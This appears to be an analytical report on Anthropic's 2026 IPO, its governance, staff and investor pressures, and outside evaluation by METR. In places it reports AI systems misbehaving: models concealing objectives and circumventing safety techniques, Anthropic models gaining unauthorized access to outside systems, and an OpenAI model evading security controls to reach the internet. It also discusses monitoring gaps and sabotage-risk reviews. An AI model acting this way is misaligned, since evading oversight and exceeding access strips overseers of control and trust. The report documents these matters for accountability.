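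Public shareholders also expect growth. On November 30 Anthropic's market value was $1.32 trillion, according to the Chinese market report *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (金融界, 2026). That was about 16 times its annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October, so investors were paying mostly for future sales.

If outside checks delayed releases enough to lower expected future revenue by 2%, and the share price fell in proportion, shareholders would lose about $26 billion, far more than the cost of hiring evaluators. To offset that loss, the checks would have to reduce by two percentage points the chance of a disaster that wiped out the company. Investors who put that chance at 1% would reject the trade, while those who put it at 10% might accept it.

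### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted about 30% of its IPO filing, or 69,800 words, to risks (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Some of these risks are reasons for outside checks. Nolan reports that the company said its models were getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also uses Claude for a growing share of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine.

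Anthropic told investors that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). As an example, it said it had delayed training a new model while it strengthened its defenses against theft. Additional testing, whether by Anthropic's staff or by outsiders, could cause similar delays.

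Anthropic has warned generally of "backlash", but it also described specific political risks. Stanciuc reports that officials might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Even so, Anthropic expects to continue its political advocacy. These risks arise from what its leaders say in public, so a developer could admit evaluators and still avoid most of them by keeping quiet about regulation.

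Mowshowitz read the filing closely and thinks Anthropic downplays both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, because it wants to sound as much like a normal business as possible. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. He thinks its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

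In February 2026, Anthropic had already removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy, which supports his view that it does not want to slow down alone. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the change by saying that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". It also notes that a public safety grade for Anthropic was cut to 1.7 in October 2025 and stayed there while the company's value rose by more than $900 billion.

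But on November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed a training run, pushing back its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. So Mowshowitz could be right about the filing and still underestimate what the company will do. That would be awkward for investors, who would have bought shares in a more cautious company than the filing described. Understating its caution may also be useful to a company that wants to avoid committing itself, since a promise to slow down would be easier to sue over than a warning that it might.

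Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, makes the broader criticism that Anthropic counted harms only where they might cost its shareholders money. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam, and found some harms missing, such as workers losing skills because they rely on AI. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harms to everyone else. Securities law was never meant to make companies report those harms, so the omission is not unique to Anthropic. But because of it, investors who read the whole filing would still know little about the externalities that outside evaluators are supposed to study.

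### What the corporate structure can protect

Ordinary shareholders who disliked the delay or the evaluators could do little to stop them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, of which the company is selling only one (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Economic rights |
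| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Investors, including the public | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

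Even if every outside investor voted to expel METR, the founders could outvote them. They could equally outvote investors who wanted more auditors.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This helps a board that wants to spend money on outside checks. If a shareholder sues because the checks caused a delay that reduced sales, the directors can answer that the law required them to consider more than sales.

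The law mostly permits directors to weigh these interests as they see fit. A board that decided evaluators were too expensive could say it had balanced the same interests differently, and courts would rarely overrule it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a model can't bring such a suit unless they own enough shares. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but Delaware doesn't require anyone independent to check the report. Chakravorti, citing press coverage, complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort more than results.

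A company can also give up this status. xAI, which had been a benefit corporation in Nevada, did so in 2024.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, and they have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. If a chief executive tried to end outside evaluations to meet a sales target, the trustees could install directors who would refuse. The Trust also makes a hostile takeover much harder, since a buyer of every Class A share still couldn't choose most of the board.

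This protection is limited because, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over later. He also thinks the Trust is more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The founders have so far favored embedded evaluators, so the arrangement protects that policy from impatient shareholders. It would protect the policy much less if the founders changed their minds and the employees agreed.

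No share structure can free a company from needing money. Anthropic's November prospectus showed $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending against $33.2 billion of revenue over nine months, according to EconoTimes. The company may have to sell more shares or borrow to meet those commitments. Investors who can't vote can still refuse to buy shares, and a lower share price would make raising money more expensive. If investors dislike delays, they would probably put pressure on the company this way.

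Axios suggested in June that investors might discount the stock because the company is a benefit corporation. The offering showed little sign of a large discount, though nobody can observe what the company would have been worth as an ordinary corporation.

### Whether investors ask for audits

Investors have asked for information about AI risk more often than for independent checks. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to check the filing for information on material safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. It also told them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. An investor following that advice would see safety as both a protection and a possible limit on profits.

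At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, shareholders cast 37.5% of votes for a proposal requesting a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Support was high for a proposal that management opposed, but Apple would have written the report itself. There is little sign so far that any major investor has made an independent audit of severe risks a condition of buying a developer's shares.

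The largest pension and index funds have the most reason to ask for external oversight, because they own shares in nearly every listed company. A catastrophe that cost the rest of the economy $10 trillion would hurt them badly even if the developer's own shares were a tiny part of their holdings. They would therefore bear some of the losses that other investors ignore. However, the same funds also profit when businesses adopt AI quickly, and at Anthropic they would have to persuade the founders.

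Bad publicity about safety did not keep investors from buying Anthropic's shares. In September, during a public uproar over AI safety, Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that multiple sources had told Axios the company was still likely to list in 2026. Days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares, priced at $83, closed at just over $97.

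### A safety delay and a rising share price

On the day Anthropic announced the training delay, its shares opened about 7% higher, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). With roughly 13 billion shares, that added about $190 billion to the company's value. On its face, the rise suggests that investors reward caution.

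The delay probably explains little of the rise. The Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), which leaves more than 14 percentage points that the wider market doesn't explain. But 金融界 attributed the rise to rumors that November revenue had beaten expectations and to an analyst's forecast of about 10% growth in a month. Rumors had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

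Investors may also have known about the delay already. The prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month for security reasons, apparently to the same training run. The new information was that the delay would last at least six weeks, that the company might extend it in January, and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety and security work.

Anthropic's shares were already volatile. They fell by more than 10% on their second day of trading, during a wider sell-off in AI stocks (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). On November 27, the last trading day before the announcement, they rose 10.98% while the Nasdaq rose 2.31% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*). To isolate the effect of one announcement, economists normally estimate how a share behaves over 100 or more ordinary days,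 but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six.

The delay could have lowered the share price. If the revenue rumors raised it by 18% and the delay reduced it by 2%, the shares would have closed about where they did. But the price movement makes it unlikely that investors regarded the six-week delay as a disaster. A few days later, on December 3, the shares reached a record of $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

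Some buyers may have welcomed the delay because a company that delays a model to protect it better is also telling the market that the model will be worth stealing. That reaction has little to do with safety, and it would reward developers for announcing that their models are dangerous, whether or not they let anyone check. In the same essay, Amodei called for mandatory independent testing, but Anthropic itself chose the delay and will decide in January whether it has made enough progress to resume.

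## Hiring and keeping staff

Anthropic's founders can outvote every outside shareholder, but they still need researchers to train the next model. Nolan (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that relatively few people have the experience to train and improve frontier models. These researchers' work affects how quickly a company's models improve and how easily it can recruit others. When a developer loses its best researchers to a rival, its own progress slows and the rival's speeds up.

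Staff also know things that customers and investors don't, such as whether a manager cut a test short. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that, without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies accountable, according to The Hill. METR's embedded team at Anthropic can now see some of what staff see, but it has six people, while Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees.

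Staff don't always use their leverage in favor of oversight. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and within five days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. No staff protest since then has worked as quickly or as completely.

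### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei believes that hiring can spread good safety practices from one company to the next, which he calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works. When Anthropic becomes known for a responsible practice, some candidates join because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

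He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate these forces because they work quietly. He also admits that the leading company can do the most to raise its rivals' standards, but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

Competition for researchers would spread the cheapest practices most easily. In an invented example, a rival loses ten researchers a year to Anthropic because it lacks a practice that Anthropic has adopted, and each loss costs it $2 million in delays and higher pay for a replacement. The rival should adopt the practice if it costs less than $20 million a year. It would readily publish a safety policy for $1 million, but it would pay $100 million for embedded evaluators only if it were losing more than 50 researchers a year.

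Amodei has a stake in this account, because it justifies Anthropic's decision to build frontier models at all. He doesn't name the practice involved in any actual case, and a company can be "interested" in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite a practice merely to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits.

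Anthropic's interviews make that worry plausible. According to Fortune (2026), the company asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Most applicants can guess the answer Anthropic hopes for. One applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had honestly said they would not be happy.

The safety framework is the most plausible example of a practice that spread this way. It is a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account. However, the British government had asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised frameworks at a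 second summit the following May. Government pressure alone could therefore explain the spread.

Hiring concerns explain embedded evaluation less well. OpenAI published its principles only ten days after Amodei's call, too soon for many candidates to have turned the company down over the issue, and it was already under pressure over the Hugging Face hack.

Competition for staff has had a clearer effect on pay than on cooperation with external oversight. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI let new employees' stock options vest sooner and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million to fend off recruiters. Developers therefore respond to the risk of losing researchers, but it is much less certain that enough researchers would turn down a job because a developer resists oversight.

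### Who attracts and keeps researchers

Anthropic leads on the available measures of hiring and retention. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* and OODA Loop report the figures in the first two rows of the table, which come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers. The third row comes from Zeki Data, a British firm whose figures Nolan published in August 2026.

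| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff hired from 2021 to early 2023 who were still there two years later | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Engineers hired for each one who left, 2025 | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 (all of Google) | 2.07 |
| Research and advanced engineering staff hired for each one who left | 22 (2025) | 5.7 (2025) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 (2025) |

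SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Zeki used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies and left out managers, interns and non-technical staff. Its ratios exaggerate Anthropic's lead, because a fast-growing company hires many people for each one it loses. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If each company had lost 10% of these staff in a year at those growth rates, Anthropic would have hired about 16 people for each one who left, OpenAI 11 and DeepMind 4, so much of the gap would exist even if all three were equally good at keeping people.

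Another weakness of the 80% retention rate is that it describes people who joined when Anthropic was a small start-up, while most of today's staff arrived much later. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for only about nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026). In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

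Safety is only one of several reasons to choose Anthropic. Current and former DeepMind staff blamed departures from the company on cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Zeki's researchers also pointed to DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing, including a six-month embargo on some papers. None of these reasons is about outside evaluators, although a researcher who dislikes secrecy might welcome such evaluators.

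Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). For 5,000 employees, that comes to at least $6 billion a year. If a reputation for openness let Anthropic hire the same people for 2% less, it would save $120 million a year. That could pay for a substantial team of evaluators, but it would not cover the $1 billion a year that delay cost the larger hypothetical developer described earlier.

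### What Meta's offers bought

In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million to join its new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Amodei refused to match such offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues.

Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* lists 41 publicly reported moves between frontier developers from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, including 13 in June 2025. The count is rough, because reporters were watching Meta closely that summer and another Keenable search over nearly the same period found only 21 moves. Still, Meta attracted these researchers despite a much weaker reputation for safety than Anthropic's, and it declined to sign the EU's code of practice that same summer.

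Meta found it harder to keep the new recruits. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI within weeks. A year later, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) listed Meta among the companies struggling to keep staff. But others stayed. Shengjia Zhao, who came from OpenAI, was still Meta's chief scientist in July 2026. In 2025, Meta hired three researchers and engineers for each one it lost. A developer with enough money can evidently recruit good people without offering them much on safety, at least for a while.

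### The OpenAI resignations of 2024

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to devote far more of its effort to security, monitoring and safety research, but he did not ask for outside inspectors. OpenAI broke up the team and set up a board safety committee that at first included Altman.

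The departures had a clearer effect on employees' freedom to speak. Reporters revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from them.

The 13 employees who wrote the June 2024 letter asked all the leading developers to go further. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogs claims about AI, lists their four requests: no agreements that bar criticism over risks, an anonymous way to report concerns, a culture that permits taking criticism to regulators and the public, and no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed. These measures would help outsiders learn about problems but would not let them inspect anything. California's SB 53 later enacted part of what the letter sought. It protects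 some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### Protests in 2026

As the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use in February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to hold to the same limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The employees did not ask for outside oversight. OpenAI soon made its own Pentagon deal, which critics said allowed broad military use, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

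The largest staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. They also did not ask their employers to admit inspectors. But in a coordinated slowdown, someone would have to check that every company complied, so the signers were indirectly asking for outside oversight.

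Management at OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter. Amodei signed it, both companies endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These shares understate support among researchers, because the staff totals include everyone who lists the company as an employer on LinkedIn. But 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. Few employees are likely to sign a letter that their bosses oppose if so many preferred to stay anonymous on this one.

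Jacob Coxon complained under his own name when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had worked for three years on the early stages of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process".

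Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and kept his job. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from current models low. Anthropic had issued no corporate response by then, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). The company committed to embedded evaluators that month, but there is no public evidence that Coxon's resignation was the reason.

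In November, Coxon joined the listing-day protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. The protesters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI by themselves. Anthropic is unlikely to accept such a ban unilaterally, since automating AI research is central to its business plan.

Five days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The story drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

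Mills does not mention any demand for outside evaluators. One idea under debate, never selling the strongest models, could make evaluators' job harder, because only the few whom companies let inside could test those models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic announced its training delay six days after the story, though it had already disclosed part of the delay to investors.

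### Why worried staff may lose influence

An employee who resigns in protest gets attention once but no longer has a say in the company's decisions. Suppose 200 of a developer's 1,000 researchers would object if it expelled its evaluators. If 100 of those 200 resign over something else and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't object, the share who would object falls from 20% to 10%. People who leave can strengthen a more careful rival, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic, but not if they leave the industry, as Coxon did.

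Anthropic could also lose its advantage with these recruits. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. If that view spreads, the people who care most about outside checks may stop applying.

Shares also discourage staff from protesting. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares there would have vested (become his to keep). He still had shares in OpenAI, and few people would give up so much. An employee whose shares vest evenly over four years forfeits more than 80% of them by leaving after nine months. Staff who stay also lose money when caution lowers the share price. An employee with $5 million in stock would lose $100,000 if outside checks lowered the price by 2%.

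Anthropic's stock market listing could weaken this effect. It made many employees rich, and Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raises the possibility that they will leave. Staff who no longer need the money are also freer to stay and object, which would help external oversight more than leaving would.

In the longer run, AI may reduce developers' dependence on researchers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Junior technical positions have become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and its managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy than on technical expertise. For now, this probably strengthens the position of senior staff, because human attention limits how much the agents can get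 done. If agents learn to exercise that judgment too, a developer could lose a team of researchers without falling far behind.

Automation also makes it harder for staff to know what their company is doing. Even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce, so they rely on monitoring tools. Employees can't warn the public that an agent skipped a test if nobody read the log.

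## How cooperation has changed as revenues have grown

Anthropic's annualized sales grew from about $100 million at the end of 2023 to $81 billion by the end of October 2026. That growth should have made the company less cooperative with external oversight if money erodes cooperation, and more cooperative if customers, courts and investors reward it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI became more cooperative in some ways and less in others.

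### The record since 2023

The table lists the main acts alongside each developer's revenue at roughly the time. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the figures are recent sales projected over a full year, taken from company statements and press reports. For Google and Meta, they are the whole company's revenue in the previous year, mostly from advertising. Decisions to pause or shelve a model show how much revenue a developer will put at risk for safety, although they are not cooperation with outsiders because the company makes them alone.

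| Date | Developer | Yearly revenue | What it did | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | under $1 billion | Let outsiders test GPT-4 before release | Advance |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | about $0.1 billion | Promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | Advance |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | about $4 billion; under $1 billion | Agreed to government testing | Advance |
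| March 2025 | Google | $350 billion | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety report | Retreat |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | under $10 billion | Gave some testers only days, released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and allowed itself weaker safeguards if a rival released a risky model | Retreat |
| July 2025 | xAI | under $0.5 billion | Released Grok 4 about six weeks before its safety report | Retreat |
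| July 2025 | Meta | $165 billion | Declined to sign the EU's code of practice | Retreat |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | about $7 billion | Published a risk report together with METR's review of it | Advance |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $14 billion | Dropped its promise to pause | Retreat |
| February to March 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | $14 billion; $400 billion; $200 billion; over $20 billion | Joined a METR study of AI agents used inside the companies | Advance |
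| July to August 2026 | OpenAI | about $40 billion | Paused some training | Advance |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | about $50 billion | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Advance |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | $81 billion | Gave METR employee-like access | Advance |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | about $50 billion | Named four outside groups for a pilot | Advance |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $81 billion (October) | Delayed training its next model | Advance |

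Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic rose through nearly all of this period, so revenue growth alone can't explain why the companies became less cooperative and then more so. Most of the reductions in cooperation came between March 2025 and February 2026. The steps toward cooperation that demanded the most from the companies came after July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack.

Early steps toward cooperation required little sacrifice from developers. Anthropic's promise to pause did not constrain it in 2023, because its models were nowhere near dangerous enough to trigger a pause. Pessimists expected companies to make promises while these had no effect on their business and drop them once they did, and the record up to February 2026 largely fits that view. The second half of 2026 is harder for them to explain.

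### Less testing and later reports in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation probably does make routine tests more efficient, but it doesn't help find a capability that nobody has thought to test for.

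Companies also began to dispute which models needed a safety report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without one, calling the release experimental. Both companies, like xAI, had promised at the 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how they handled severe risks.

The clause about rivals appeared in OpenAI's revised safety framework the same month. Under it, OpenAI might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, say so publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision in a footnote.

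Such a clause ties each company's precautions to those of its least careful competitor. If a developer requires three layers of protection before it sells a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and a rival sells a similar model with one, the developer could drop to two without breaking its commitment. A third company with the same clause could then cite both of them to justify reducing its own protections.

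Competition is the most likely cause of these retreats, since rivals were releasing models every few weeks. Politics had also changed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order requiring developers to report their safety tests. Customers did nothing obvious to discourage the retreats, and OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $6 billion to more than $20 billion that year.

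### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic dropped its safety promise to pause in the same month that it refused the Pentagon's terms and accepted the loss of a government customer. Neither greed nor principle alone explains both decisions.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the policy change among nine actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's stated values. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed actions from the past year that had cost the company money, including strong safeguards against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive but thinks Anthropic had to take several of them for other reasons.

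Jared Kaplan had attributed the change to competition. The law may also have contributed. SB 53 is meant to make companies keep their promises, but because a company that breaks a strict promise in its published framework may now also break the law, it may have given companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. Calvin objects that this document is weaker and has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Amodei again cited flexibility.

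Anthropic weakened its commitments but gave outsiders more to check. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a first risk report, presented as practice for possible future obligations. Full reports followed in February and August 2026. Anthropic had in effect replaced a promise to pause with a promise to explain why it was safe to continue. An explanation costs much less in lost sales than a pause, but outside reviewers can at least test it.

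### What METR saw and what the public saw

Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026 METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or its developer. Anthropic then sent a revised version, which METR also reviewed and expected the company to publish without substantive changes (METR, 2026). Much the same happened that spring with the report on automated research that METR had found inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic acted on criticism in both cases, although rewriting a report is easier than changing a model.

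Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to July 15. It raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed the section on this risk in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had narrow access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on the internal version of the Risk Report, and they call their work relatively lightweight. They began it before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

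METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the estimate of low risk will stop holding as the models improve, even if Anthropic's safety work stays as good as it is now.

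The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, and without METR could not have known it.

METR had much deeper access for two assessments it published on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In the other assessment, it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development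 amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), contrasted this finding with Amodei's calls to slow down.

The public saw less of the evidence this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and describe in general terms the kinds of evidence removed.

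The stated reason is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals. It also shows how revenue can reduce openness even when the company is no less willing to cooperate. As an evaluator sees more of a commercially valuable process, the company has more to keep from the public. Readers have to trust METR's judgment because they can't check its reasoning.

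Preparing for outside review can help a developer find problems before the reviewer reads anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth in August, while assembling transcripts to send to METR, in a batch the first search had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

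OpenAI also opened its internal monitoring to outside testers, who found gaps, and it then widened the monitoring.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training for its next model, Astra. It used the time to better isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. It held back some larger training runs until it had set stricter requirements, and restarted the main one on August 28.

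OpenAI was also cautious because, as it told Axios on August 7, it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the most serious category in its framework (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Astra may be the first model that a frontier developer has publicly slowed because of such abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic had held back Mythos from general sale over similar concerns in April, but only after finishing the model.

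By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI had begun monitoring everything the model did internally, including its written reasoning. It also required new models to pass an alignment test before staff could use them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models later that month, after one got around security controls and reached the internet.

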